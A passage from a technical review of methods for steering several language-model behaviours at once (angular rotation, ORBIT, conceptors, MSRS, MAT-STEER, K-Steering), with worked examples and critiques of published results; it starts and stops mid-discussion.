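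The appendices do not make clear what caused the gain. The appendix on warmth describes the method as removing the projection of one vector onto the other, and mentions removing sycophancy from warmth. This changes the vectors, but it isn't the published change of coordinates, and its effect depends on which vector is changed. In the toy example, subtracting u₁ and adding u₂ gives a projection on warmth of 0.4. Removing the sycophancy part from the warmth vector first would lower this to 0.04, while removing the warmth part from the sycophancy vector would raise it to 1. Different steering strengths could also explain the gain.

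Ogasawara and colleagues also tested setting levels on pairs of behaviours with similar vectors, such as power-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems, which had a cosine of 0.87. They scored each behaviour by the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answer options, then measured how much this difference varied as they changed the strength of the other behaviour. Over ten combinations with high cosines, the average standard deviation was 1.51 for ordinary addition and 0.83 for levels set in the new coordinates. When they set levels one after the other without the new coordinates, the average was 0.98 for the behaviour set first and 0.36 for the one set second, which shows that the order problem occurs in a real model.

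The new method also let steering move the measured behaviour over a wider range. With the other behaviour at −1, the range rose from 1.55 under addition to 3.22, and with it at +1, from 1.79 to 3.51. On Qwen3 8B, however, the range rose only from 0.54 to 0.69 with the other behaviour at −1, and fell from 0.62 to 0.38 with it at +1.

Scores for answer options may also poorly predict what the model writes. When a language model judged open-ended answers on a 10-point scale, the new method had only a slightly wider range than addition (2.2 against 1.9, and 3.3 against 2.8). Setting levels one after another had a range of 0.1 to 0.2 points, although it had nearly matched the new method on the answer options.

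Changing coordinates isn't always worthwhile. In a further test on Llama 3.1 8B, steering for truthfulness, lower toxicity and less bias worked slightly better on all three when the levels were set without the new coordinates. On truthfulness, the model scored 84.0% without them and 78.5% with them, compared with 63.0% when unsteered.

### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a steering vector to an activation changes its length as well as its direction. Most current models normalise the activation before each attention or feed-forward network, so its direction matters more than its length. Activations also grow longer through the layers, so the same steering strength can be relatively large in one layer and small in another.

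Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, therefore rotate activations in a fixed plane. The axes b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. For b₁ they compute a difference of means at each layer and take the one most similar to the rest. For b₂ they use the main direction in which the layers' vectors vary, after removing the part along b₁. If P projects onto the plane, then rotating to an angle θ from b₁ gives

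h′ = h − Ph + ‖Ph‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The rotation leaves the part of the activation outside the plane unchanged and preserves the length of the part inside. For example, an in-plane part of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (5, 0) at 0°, (0, 5) at 90° and (−5, 0) at 180°. If we ignore changes in length, addition and ablation also rotate the activation, but in the plane spanned by the activation and the steering direction. Ablation leaves the activation at 90° to the steering direction, and addition can never turn it by a full 180°.

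An adaptive version rotates only activations with a positive component along b₁, which suits removing a behaviour. It kept the text closer to normal than rotating every activation did, especially in models with 3 billion parameters. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on the behaviour in five of six models, so the choice of plane matters. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that their way of choosing the plane is heuristic and may not suit every behaviour.

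The method handles only one behaviour. If it rotates in several overlapping planes one after the other, the result again depends on the order, because each rotation can undo part of the previous one.

### One rotation for several behaviours

ORBIT extends angular steering to several behaviours by making a single rotation in a joint subspace. Ghasemi and colleagues first build a plane for each behaviour. The plane's main axis, a, is the behaviour's difference of means, scaled to length 1. The other axis is the first principal component of the differences between contrastive pairs, made perpendicular to a. They then put the axes of all k planes into one matrix and use SVD to find a perpendicular basis for the joint subspace, dropping nearly redundant directions. The joint subspace has at most 2k dimensions.

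For each token, the method then decides which behaviours need correcting. It calculates a gate for each:

gᵢ = max(0, −aᵢ·h)

The gate is zero if the activation already points towards the behaviour. Otherwise, it equals the distance by which the activation points away. The gates weight the main axes to give a combined target:

r = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + … + gₖaₖ

If every gate is zero, the activation stays as it is. If not, ORBIT scales r to length 1, calls the result t, and turns the whole in-subspace part of the activation to point along it:

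h′ = h − Ph + ‖Ph‖t

With the earlier vectors u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), an activation whose in-subspace part is (−1, −0.5) has a projection of −1 on each vector, so both gates are 1 and r is (1.6, 0.8). Turning the in-subspace part to point along r, while keeping its length of 1.12, gives (1, 0.5), which has a projection of 1 on each vector.

Because r is scaled to length 1, only the proportions between the gates affect the rotation. An activation that points slightly away from a behaviour turns just as completely as one that points strongly away. For the same reason, a behaviour that the model already expresses can be lost while ORBIT corrects another. Suppose two behaviours have perpendicular axes and the in-subspace part is (3, −1). The model already expresses the first behaviour, so its gate is 0, and the gate for the second is 1. The target is then (0, 1), and the result is (0,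 3.16), which makes the second behaviour strong but removes the component for the first.

Ghasemi and colleagues write that gating preserves tokens that already express the desired behaviour. By their formulas, this holds only for tokens that express all of the target behaviours. A token that expresses only some of them can lose those, and the loss is worse when the vectors are opposed. For example, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45, so correcting only for "expert" leaves the activation pointing away from "concise".

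The damage is limited because ORBIT edits only the normalised copy of the residual stream that each attention or feed-forward network takes as input. It makes this edit before each of them, at the token currently being processed. The stream still contains the original component, but these networks do not receive it.

Rotation has little effect when the in-subspace part is short, so Ghasemi and colleagues offer an optional boost. After the rotation, they add

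α(g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₖδₖ)

where δᵢ is the difference of means for behaviour i, projected onto that behaviour's plane. Since the plane's main axis is the same difference of means, the projection changes nothing. The boost is therefore ordinary additive steering with a gate for each behaviour, and vectors of unequal length can again have unequal influence.

The boost contributes much of ORBIT's effect. For pairs of traits in Qwen 2.5 7B, the average score was about 1.7 out of 10 without steering, 2.43 with rotation alone and 3.51 with a normal-sized boost added. Doubling the boost raised the score to 4.12, but coherence fell from 82 to 57 out of 100.

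### How well ORBIT controls several behaviours

Ghasemi and colleagues used two benchmarks. ToneBank has 1,184 questions and five tones: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. TraitFactory has 1,077 questions and 13 personality traits. The main tests used five of these traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. Within each group of five, the researchers steered each behaviour alone and every pair and set of three together. A language model rated each target behaviour from 0 to 10 and coherence from 0 to 100.

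They also report a geometric gain, which penalises uneven control. It is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes, with a minus sign if any target behaviour failed to increase. Rises of 4 and 1 give a gain of 2, while a rise of 4 and a fall of 1 give −2. Each cell in the table gives the score, coherence and geometric gain for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Benchmark | Behaviours steered | Score without steering | Addition | ORBIT |
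|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank | 1 | 3.80 | 5.75 / 87.7 / +2.52 | 6.11 / 87.8 / +2.76 |
| ToneBank | 2 | 5.06 | 5.72 / 86.2 / +0.44 | 5.94 / 88.0 / +0.81 |
| ToneBank | 3 | 5.22 | 5.49 / 86.1 / −0.13 | 5.79 / 88.0 / +0.02 |
| TraitFactory | 1 | 1.43 | 2.69 / 89.3 / +2.30 | 3.99 / 89.7 / +4.36 |
| TraitFactory | 2 | 1.76 | 2.50 / 88.0 / +0.49 | 4.03 / 89.0 / +2.32 |
| TraitFactory | 3 | 1.92 | 2.33 / 86.3 / +0.11 | 3.75 / 90.1 / +0.99 |

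ORBIT had the higher score in every row here, and its lead was largest on traits. Results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were broadly similar, except that addition had a slightly higher average score than ORBIT for sets of three tones. Addition's geometric gain on those sets was just below zero, while ORBIT's was positive. Coherence was about 84 to 90 for both methods in all three models, compared with 90 to 94 without steering.

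ORBIT's gains shrink as behaviours are added. Averaged over the three models, ORBIT raised the tone score by 2.5 points for one tone, 1.1 for two and 0.5 for three. For one, two and three traits, the gains were 2.1, 1.9 and 1.7 points. An average gain can also include losses on individual behaviours. With three tones in Llama 3.2 3B, the score for the worst-performing tone fell by 0.99 points, the same as under addition.

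Some of this shrinkage may come from the ratings. Each tone appears equally often among the singles, the pairs and the sets of three, so the average score without steering should be about the same in all three. Instead, it rises from 3.80 to 5.22. The judge probably rates a behaviour differently when it rates several at once.

The geometric gains also need caution. For a single behaviour, the gain should equal the rise in score, but on TraitFactory the gain is 4.36 and the score rises by only 2.56. The paper also reports conflicting figures for how often a target trait improved when pairs were steered in this model. The figures are 57% for ORBIT and 32% for addition in the text, but 81% and 42% in an appendix table. ORBIT is ahead in both sets, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the lead.

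When a judge from a different model family scored the outputs, ORBIT still beat addition on pairs and sets of three traits in Qwen, but their order reversed for single traits. On 15 random pairs drawn from all 13 traits, ORBIT scored 4.67, compared with 3.51 for the next-best method and 3.14 without steering, but it had the lowest coherence, at 84.9. On six short tests of knowledge and reasoning, ORBIT's accuracy usually stayed within three percentage points of the unsteered model's.

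ORBIT's lead over addition does not show how much rotation itself helps, because ORBIT edited every layer and addition edited only one. Ghasemi and colleagues argue that rotation makes it possible to edit every layer, since repeated additions build up in length and damage the text. They also compared ORBIT with simpler ways of combining rotations, such as applying them in turn or averaging their effects. When the targets were empathy and sycophancy, the simpler methods left sycophancy at about 2, where it started, while ORBIT raised it to 3.44 and raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75. They do not say whether ORBIT used its boost in this test, so the joint subspace may not account for all of the improvement. For the opposed pair of concise and expert, ORBIT averaged 7.03, barely above the 6.91 from averaging the rotations.

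ORBIT can also raise one behaviour and lower another by reversing the axis of the unwanted one. Steering Llama 3.2 3B to be more casual and less expert raised the casual score from 1.50 to 8.19 and cut the expert score from 7.31 to 1.41, but coherence fell from 95 to 84. This combination is easy because casual writing tends to sound less expert anyway.

With four and five tones in Llama 3.1 8B, ORBIT scored 5.16 and 4.90, while addition scored 4.64 and 4.58. The researchers give no unsteered scores for four or five tones, but the unsteered model averaged 5.16 on sets of three, so steering may not have raised the scores.

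ORBIT also outscored methods that require training. K-Steering, which uses a trained classifier, hardly changed the trait scores for pairs and sets of three. MAT-STEER, which learns its vectors and gates, raised the score for pairs of traits in Llama 3.1 8B from 1.42 to only 1.51, while ORBIT reached 3.08. On another dataset, the aim was to make Llama 3 8B more helpful, coherent and concise. Without its boost, ORBIT left helpfulness almost unchanged at 3.47 out of 4, raised coherence from 3.68 to 3.76 and cut verbosity from 2.71 to 2.50. MAT-STEER and MSRS, which trains subspaces, did worse than no steering on all three measures. Their settings may have suited this test poorly, since Ghasemi and colleagues took MAT-STEER's layer from earlier work on a different Llama model.

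## What do logical operations and trained subspaces add?

The methods so far represent each behaviour with one or two directions and combine these directions through sums or rotations. Conceptors instead represent each behaviour with a matrix and combine the matrices using matrix versions of AND, OR and NOT. Other methods train the edit on examples, so it can depend on the activation in ways that averaging would miss.

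### Keeping strong directions and fading weak ones

A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions along which a set of activations is strong and fades the others. Herbert Jaeger developed conceptors to control recurrent neural networks. The calculation starts from R, the average of hhᵀ over the activations. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀRu is the average squared component along u, or the energy in that direction. The conceptor is

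C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

Here α is the aperture, not a steering strength. The formula gives the matrix C that balances keeping Ch close to h, for activations h in the set, against keeping the entries of C small. A larger aperture puts less weight on small entries, so C keeps more of h.

Along a principal direction of R with energy σ, the conceptor multiplies the activation by

γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

At α = 10, α⁻² is 0.01, so a direction with energy 1 keeps about 0.99 of its component, one with energy 0.01 keeps 0.5, and one with energy 0.0001 keeps about 0.01. A projection matrix would keep or remove each direction completely.

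Adding up these factors gives a soft count of dimensions, which is 1.5 in the example. The quota is this count divided by the number of entries in the activation vector, here 1.5/3 = 0.5. Unlike the effective rank, the count depends on scale. If every activation had ten times the norm, the energies would be 100 times as large and the count would rise to about 2.5. Because activation norms grow through the layers, a fixed aperture tends to give a higher count in later ones.

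In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) used the quota to choose layers. They built conceptors from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences about sentiment, political leaning or depression, and compared the quota at each layer with how well a probe separated the two sides on other datasets. In Qwen2.5-3B, the quota correlated with probe separation at 0.84 to 0.96 on five of six datasets, while the share of variance in the top ten directions correlated at 0.30 or less. In Gemma 2 2B, neither measure was clearly better.

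The correlation of 0.96 is of limited use because it comes from a dataset on which the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.96 to 0.99 at every layer, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. The soft count is also a poor measure of the behaviours themselves at this aperture. In Gemma 2 2B it averaged 196 to 198 for all three, close to the maximum of 200 for 200 sentences, because the conceptor kept nearly every direction that the examples spanned.

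### AND, OR and NOT

For conceptors A and B, the operations are

NOT A = I − A

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

The logical operations need only the matrices, not the original activations. The table shows their effect along a principal direction that A and B share.

| A keeps | B keeps | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
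| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The operations behave like ordinary logic when the factors are close to 0 or 1, but differ from it at intermediate factors, as the last row shows. In logic, "A and not A" is always false. If a conceptor A scales a direction by one half, however, "A and not A" still scales that direction by one third.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, first applied these matrices to steering language models. They replaced the activation h with βCh, where C is the conceptor and β sets the strength, and tested whether the model would perform simple tasks such as giving a word's antonym. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, conceptors reached 52% accuracy on antonyms. Adding the average activation from the examples reached 21%, or 31% after subtracting a general average from it.

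They also combined pairs of tasks, such as translation into French and antonyms. For all three pairs, joining two conceptors with AND worked better than averaging two steering vectors. These are one-word tasks in an older model, so the results are limited evidence about behaviours such as sycophancy.

### When AND and AND-NOT work

AND keeps only directions that both conceptors keep, so Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues expected it to work only for behaviours whose subspaces overlap. Using the ten strongest directions for each behaviour, they found an overlap of about 0.19 between sentiment and political leaning, 0.20 between political leaning and depression, and 0.34 between sentiment and depression.

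They describe sentiment and political leaning as nearly orthogonal. However, random ten-dimensional subspaces would overlap by only about 0.004 in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries. Some of the overlap may come from features of text in general, because R includes the average activation, and one shared direction out of ten is enough for an overlap of 0.1.

The operations were tested on Gemma 2 2B with 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of topics. In each question, one option matched both topics, one matched only the first, one only the second, and one was neutral. The table gives the probabilities of some of these options before and after steering.

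| Pair | Overlap | AND: both topics | AND-NOT: wanted topic only | AND-NOT: unwanted topic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, not political leaning | 0.19 | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.27 → 0.33 | little change from 0.28 |
| Abortion, not LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.34 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.31 → 0.22 |

AND raised the probability of the "both" option about equally for the two pairs, which does not support the expected role of overlap. The model's final choices fit the expectation somewhat better, since AND did not make it choose "both" more often for sentiment and political leaning. The pairs may also differ less in overlap than they appear to in the table, since their overlaps at layer 15 were about 0.28 and 0.53.

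AND-NOT was more selective. It made the wanted topic more likely in both pairs, and in the second pair it also made the unwanted topic less likely. For sentiment, much of the gain came from the neutral option, which fell from 0.20 to 0.12. The experiment did not test the obvious alternative of adding one steering vector and subtracting the other, so it does not show that this selectivity requires a conceptor.

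### Fewer broken outputs

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues applied conceptors in two ways. Replacement uses βCh, like Postmus and Abreu. Interpolation moves the activation part of the way towards Ch:

h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

A setting counted as degenerate if its answers averaged more than twice the length of the unsteered ones, which usually meant the text had become repetitive. By this measure, 13% of interpolation settings were degenerate, compared with 58% for a form of additive steering.

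The gap overstates the advantage of conceptors. The 58% comes from adding the plain average activation of the training sentences. Subtracting the average for neutral sentences reduced the figure to 30%, below the 38% for conceptor replacement. The figures also depend on the strengths tested. Interpolation used a β of at most 0.8, so it could not go past Ch, while the additive methods used strengths of up to 5.

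Interpolation was safer but often weaker. With the median setting, the steered text scored higher for sentiment than the unsteered text on 40% of prompts, compared with 52% for replacement. On 500 new prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the best conceptor succeeded on 68% for sentiment, while both additive methods succeeded on 56%. The best conceptor reached only 53% for political leaning and 54% for depression, and these rates are hard to distinguish from chance with 500 prompts.

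### Can a conceptor do whatever addition does?

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that conceptors can achieve any effect that additive steering can. They built each conceptor from activations on both sides of a contrast, such as positive and negative sentences. In Gemma, the ten strongest directions of these activations contained at least 95% of the squared length of the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative sentences. The conceptor therefore keeps this difference direction, but that does not mean the conceptor can push activations along it.

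A conceptor's factors lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying by βC with a positive β cannot reverse a component along a principal direction. Suppose the first axis runs from negative to positive sentiment and the activation is (−1, 2). Adding (3, 0) gives (2, 2), which is positive on that axis. A conceptor with factors 0.99 and 0.5, used with β = 2, gives (−1.98, 2), which is more negative on that axis than the original activation. For any activation h, h·(Ch) is never negative, so a conceptor cannot turn h by more than 90°.

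An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this. The table shows how often steering made Gemma 2 2B's text express more of the prompt's own sentiment.

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 76% | 48% | 62% |
| Difference of means, towards positive | 64% | 16% | 40% |
| Difference of means, towards negative | 21% | 72% | 48% |

The score counts steering as a failure when it makes the answer to a negative prompt more positive, although an operator may want that. Even by this score, choosing the vector's sign to match the prompt would give an average of 68%, above the conceptor's 62%. The main comparison left out these ordinary vectors. Instead, it used a difference of means that subtracted the average for neutral sentences from the average for positive and negative sentences together, which points towards sentiment in general.

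Conceptors seem better suited to amplifying a topic than to steering the model toward one side. In a test with political questions and a system prompt that described the model as a Republican, neutral answers disappeared, while the share of left-leaning answers rose from 50% to 54% and the share of right-leaning answers from 44% to 46%.

### How much does the matrix contribute?

A conceptor edit usually includes other operations, such as scaling, and these could be responsible for its effect. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested this for an edit that uses NOT to suppress a behaviour:

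h′ = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

Here m is the average activation for texts with the behaviour, and C comes from the variation around that average. The experiments used β = 2 and an aperture of 0.05, a setting taken from earlier GPT-J work. At this aperture, doubling more than offsets the shrinkage from NOT. If C keeps 0.1 of a direction, NOT leaves 0.9, and doubling turns this into 1.8. Across seven behaviours and three models, all 21 edits stretched every direction by a factor of at least 1.66.

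They then compared the full edit with one that left out C but kept m and the doubling. Across 480 pairs of responses on four behaviours, including sycophancy, the matrix changed the text in 285 pairs but had no consistent effect on the behaviour. The average difference for each combination of model and behaviour was between −4.75 and 5.25 points out of 100, and every 95% interval included zero, though some were wide enough to allow a meaningful effect.

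This result applies to one setting, not to conceptors in general. With an aperture of 2, all 21 edits would shrink at least one direction, but Razdan and Balamurugan did not generate text at that aperture. Their control would still be useful for other conceptor methods. Replacing the activation h with βCh also combines filtering with scaling, and comparing the result with the unsteered model cannot separate their effects.

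They also show that NOT does not erase information the way ablation can. If a conceptor shrinks a component to a tenth of its size, a newly trained probe can recover it by multiplying by ten. In their tests, such probes detected the behaviours with 89.3% accuracy both before and after the edit. A method that removes one direction chosen to block linear probes reduced the accuracy to 66.3%.

### MSRS: separate and shared subspaces

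Multi-Subspace Representation Steering (MSRS) trains a separate subspace for each behaviour and one that all the behaviours share. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models*, built it on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which edits activations inside a small trained subspace:

h′ = h + Vᵀ(Wh + b − Vh)

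The rows of V are perpendicular and have length 1. Vh gives the coordinates of h in the subspace, and Wh + b gives the coordinates that replace them. Training adjusts V, W and b. The new coordinates can differ between activations, whereas parameterised steering moves every activation to the same level.

MSRS divides the rows of V into blocks and uses SVD to decide how large each block should be:

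1. Average the activations for each behaviour, put the averages in one matrix and apply SVD. The shared block gets the fewest directions whose singular values add up to at least 60% of the total.
2. Take the behaviours one at a time. Remove the parts of a behaviour's activations that lie in the shared block or in the blocks of earlier behaviours, apply SVD to what is left, and keep the leading directions.

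With singular values of 5, 3 and 2, the shared block would get two directions, because the first accounts for only 50% of the total. Most rules for explained variance square the values, which would raise the first direction's share to 66%, so the block would get only one direction.

This procedure makes the blocks perpendicular, but the result can depend on the order of the behaviours, because later ones cannot use directions already assigned to earlier ones. It also uses the activations themselves rather than contrasts, so the shared block may partly represent features common to all text.

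A small network adds a mask m(h), with a weight between 0 and 1 for each dimension:

h′ = h + Vᵀ diag(m(h))(Wh + b − Vh)

A weight of 0 leaves a coordinate unchanged and a weight of 1 replaces it fully. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_task + 0.3 L_mask + 0.5 L_align

L_task is the usual penalty for giving the desired output a low probability. L_mask pushes the mask towards the shared block and the block for the current example's behaviour. L_align keeps V close to the directions from SVD. The formula has no separate strength setting for each behaviour, so an operator cannot turn a single behaviour up or down after training.

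Jiang and colleagues trained truthfulness together with low social bias, and instruction following together with refusal of harmful requests. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, in percent.

| Measure | No steering | Difference of means | ReFT | MSRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, probability on true answers | 45.6 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 56.3 |
| Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias | 60.8 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
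| Instruction following, win rate | 12 | 29 | 30 | 36 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 49.1 | 49.3 | 45.1 | 52.9 |

MSRS led on all four measures in this comparison, although its gain on social bias was small. The size of its lead on truthfulness is uncertain because a separate comparison of MSRS designs gives the default version a score of 52.6, which is still above ReFT's.

Dividing the subspace helped most with refusal, where the default version of MSRS scored 52.9% and an undivided subspace scored 45.1%. On social bias, both designs score 63.7% in a summary table, but MSRS scores a point lower in a more detailed one. Eight dimensions in total did best in the test of subspace size, but the scores for four dimensions match the unsteered model's exactly on all ten measures. This looks like an error, so the test provides little evidence about smaller subspaces.

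The benefit shrank as Jiang and colleagues trained more behaviours together. For each behaviour and group size, they averaged results over five random groups. The TruthfulQA column averages two multiple-choice measures, so its values differ from those above.

| Behaviours | Total dimensions | TruthfulQA | Instruction following | Refusal | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.6 | 12 | 49.1 | 70.3 |
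| 1 | 4 | 43.5 | 35 | 53.1 | 75.2 |
| 3 | 12 | 39.6 | 37 | 53.2 | 73.7 |
| 5 | 17 | 38.7 | 26 | 51.8 | 72.4 |
| 10 | 24 | 36.9 | 8 | 50.3 | 70.1 |

With ten behaviours, most of the gains disappeared, and instruction following was worse than without steering. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to interference in the shared subspace, where a few behaviours dominate. The subspace may also have been too small, since it had only 2.4 dimensions per behaviour, down from 4.

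### MAT-STEER: deciding token by token

Multi-Attribute Targeted Steering (MAT-STEER) has only one vector per behaviour, but it learns how strongly to apply each vector to each token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, use the edit

h′ = h + g₁(h)v₁ + g₂(h)v₂ + … + gₖ(h)vₖ

and then scale the result back to the original length of h. Each gate is

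gᵢ(h) = sigmoid(wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The sigmoid function turns any score into a gate between 0 and 1, so scores of −4, 0 and 4 give gates of about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should be high at "harmed" and low at "the". MAT-STEER trains its gates along with the vectors, whereas ORBIT calculates its gates from the steering directions.

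The main training objective makes the edited activations of undesirable texts resemble the activations of desirable ones. It compares whole distributions with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

(average similarity among desirable activations) + (average similarity among edited ones) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

Similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The measure is zero when the two distributions are the same, so it can detect differences in spread as well as in average. The method needs desirable and undesirable examples, but they don't have to be matched pairs.

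Three penalties limit the edit. The first applies to high gate values on desirable texts, the second to having many active gates on undesirable texts, and the third to the squared cosine between each pair of steering vectors. In the question-answering tests, the first two had a weight of 0.9 and the third 0.1.

Nguyen and colleagues trained on three question sets together. The table shows accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B. LITO is the strongest of the other steering methods overall. The fine-tuning column refers to preference training of small added weight matrices.

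| Dataset | No steering | LITO | Fine-tuning | MAT-STEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.9 | 58.6 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| Toxigen (toxicity) | 48.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 | 57.6 |
| BBQ | 51.8 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |

With a tenth of the TruthfulQA training examples, MAT-STEER reached 60.1%, higher than fine-tuning reached with all of them. On HelpSteer, where each answer has ratings for five qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, it won 56% of comparisons with LITO. Its lead over several other methods grew with the number of qualities. But these win rates only compare it with other methods, so they do not show whether each quality kept improving.

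To measure what each part of MAT-STEER contributes, the researchers added its penalties to the main objective one at a time. On TruthfulQA, the objective alone scored 53.8%. Adding the penalty for active gates on undesirable texts raised this by 2.9 points, the penalty on desirable texts by 1.7, and the orthogonality penalty by 0.6. Restoring the activation's original length added 2.1 points to the otherwise complete method. MAT-STEER's gains therefore seem to come more from its gates than from keeping its vectors orthogonal.

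The direct test of the gates compares MAT-STEER, which uses them, with editing every token, only the last token or random tokens. MAT-STEER does best, but its scores in that table are those of Llama, while the unsteered scores are those of Qwen2.5-7B. If the other rows also come from Qwen, the advantage of gating is larger than the table shows, because MAT-STEER scored 64.4% on TruthfulQA in Qwen, against 58.1% for editing every token.

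MAT-STEER performed less well when other researchers tested it. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, truthfulness rose by only 4 points and refusal of harmful requests fell from 49.1% to 42.0%. It also did poorly in the ORBIT comparisons. The models, data and tuning differed, so these results do not show which method is best, but they suggest that MAT-STEER's benefits depend on careful set-up.

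### K-Steering: following a classifier's gradient

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, do not train steering vectors at all. Their method, K-Steering, trains one classifier to recognise all the behaviours from an activation. The classifier is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units and one output score per behaviour. To steer, they define

L = (average score of behaviours to avoid) − (average score of behaviours to increase)

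and move the activation in the direction that reduces L fastest:

h′ = h − α∇L

α is again a steering strength, and the gradient ∇L lists how much L changes with each entry of h. The classifier's hidden layers let the steering direction change with the activation. With a linear classifier, the gradient would be the same for every activation, so the method would amount to adding a fixed vector. Every gradient is still a combination of the 256 weight vectors in the first layer, so the method always steers within a subspace of at most 256 dimensions.

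An operator can take several steps and recalculate the gradient after each. This helped when the steps were small, but large steps soon made the text incoherent.

Another version, meant to remove behaviours, subtracts twice the component of h along the gradient of the unwanted behaviour's score. A component of 3 becomes −3, whereas ablation would leave 0. But a component of −3 becomes 3, which would push the activation towards the unwanted behaviour. In Llama 3.2 3B, this version scored higher than ablating a difference of means for six of ten debating styles but for none of six tones of voice.

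For the main tests, Oozeer and colleagues created ToneBank, which the ORBIT study later used, and DebateMix, a set of 978 questions that a model can answer in ten debating styles. They measured success with a separate classifier on the model's final layer. The table gives the average increase in the probability of the target behaviours on ToneBank.

| Behaviours steered | OLMo 2 7B: addition / K-Steering | Llama 3.2 3B: addition / K-Steering | Mistral 7B: addition / K-Steering |
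|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 / 0.37 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.13 / 0.21 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.00 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

K-Steering did better in all but one case, though its effect was small for three behaviours. The test may favour K-Steering, because the method raises one classifier's scores and the test uses another classifier of the same design. Such classifiers can also detect changes in activations that may not appear in the text.

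The results were more mixed when a language model judged the text itself. For each model, dataset and number of behaviours, the researchers chose the combination for which the classifier showed the largest difference between the methods. The judge preferred K-Steering in 10 of the 15 cases, but in only 2 of the 5 with three behaviours.

The advantage also disappeared when both methods edited every layer. In a test on six pairs of debating styles, where one style was to be increased and the other avoided, each method did better on two pairs and they tied on the other two. So there is some evidence that non-linear directions help, but not that they solve the problem of steering several behaviours together.

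### Adding a behaviour and the cost per token

The table compares what each method needs for a new behaviour. The last column gives a rough count of the multiplications needed to edit one token when activations have 4,096 entries.

| Method | When a behaviour is added | Multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|
| Additive steering | Compute one vector and choose its strength | 4,000 |
| Conceptors | Compute one matrix and combine it with the others | 17 million |
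| MSRS (8 dimensions) | Recompute the shared subspace and train all blocks together | 100,000, plus the mask network |
| MAT-STEER (3 behaviours) | Train the vectors and gates together again | 25,000 |
| K-Steering | Retrain the classifier with another output | 2.2 million per step |

All of these are small compared with the roughly 8 billion multiplications that an 8-billion-parameter model needs for each token. Jiang and colleagues measured 102 milliseconds per token without steering, 111 with a difference of means, 116 with ReFT and 120 with MSRS. The arithmetic for adding one vector takes far less than the extra 9 milliseconds, so most of that delay probably comes from how the software inserts the edit.

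Conceptors also take up memory, about 67 megabytes per matrix at this size. Postmus and Abreu suggest avoiding the extra multiplication by merging the conceptor into the weights applied to the edited activation. In the residual stream, later layers also use that activation, so merging the conceptor into one layer's weights would not reproduce the full edit.

Training takes a moderate amount of computing. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, for three behaviours on one older graphics processor, extracting the subspaces from 1,000 examples per behaviour takes about 15 minutes, and training on 500 examples per behaviour takes about 28 minutes. But MSRS and MAT-STEER, as published, train all the behaviours together, so adding one can change how the others work.

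K-Steering can switch between combinations of known behaviours without retraining, because the operator only changes which scores enter L. But its classifier covers a fixed set of behaviours, as Ghasemi and colleagues point out. Each new combination may also need its own steering strength. Oozeer and colleagues searched for this strength in 12 rounds per combination, generating 20 texts in each round and checking their coherence.

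## Does making directions orthogonal keep behaviours separate?

Several of the methods above make the directions for different behaviours orthogonal (perpendicular). MSRS divides its subspace into perpendicular blocks, and MAT-STEER penalises cosine similarity between its vectors. This is meant to let an operator change one behaviour without affecting the others.

Orthogonality alone does not guarantee this, because later layers can mix what was separate at the edited layer, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal. If an operator steers behaviour 1 by adding a small αu₁, the side effect on behaviour 2 is approximately

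α(g₂·u₁)

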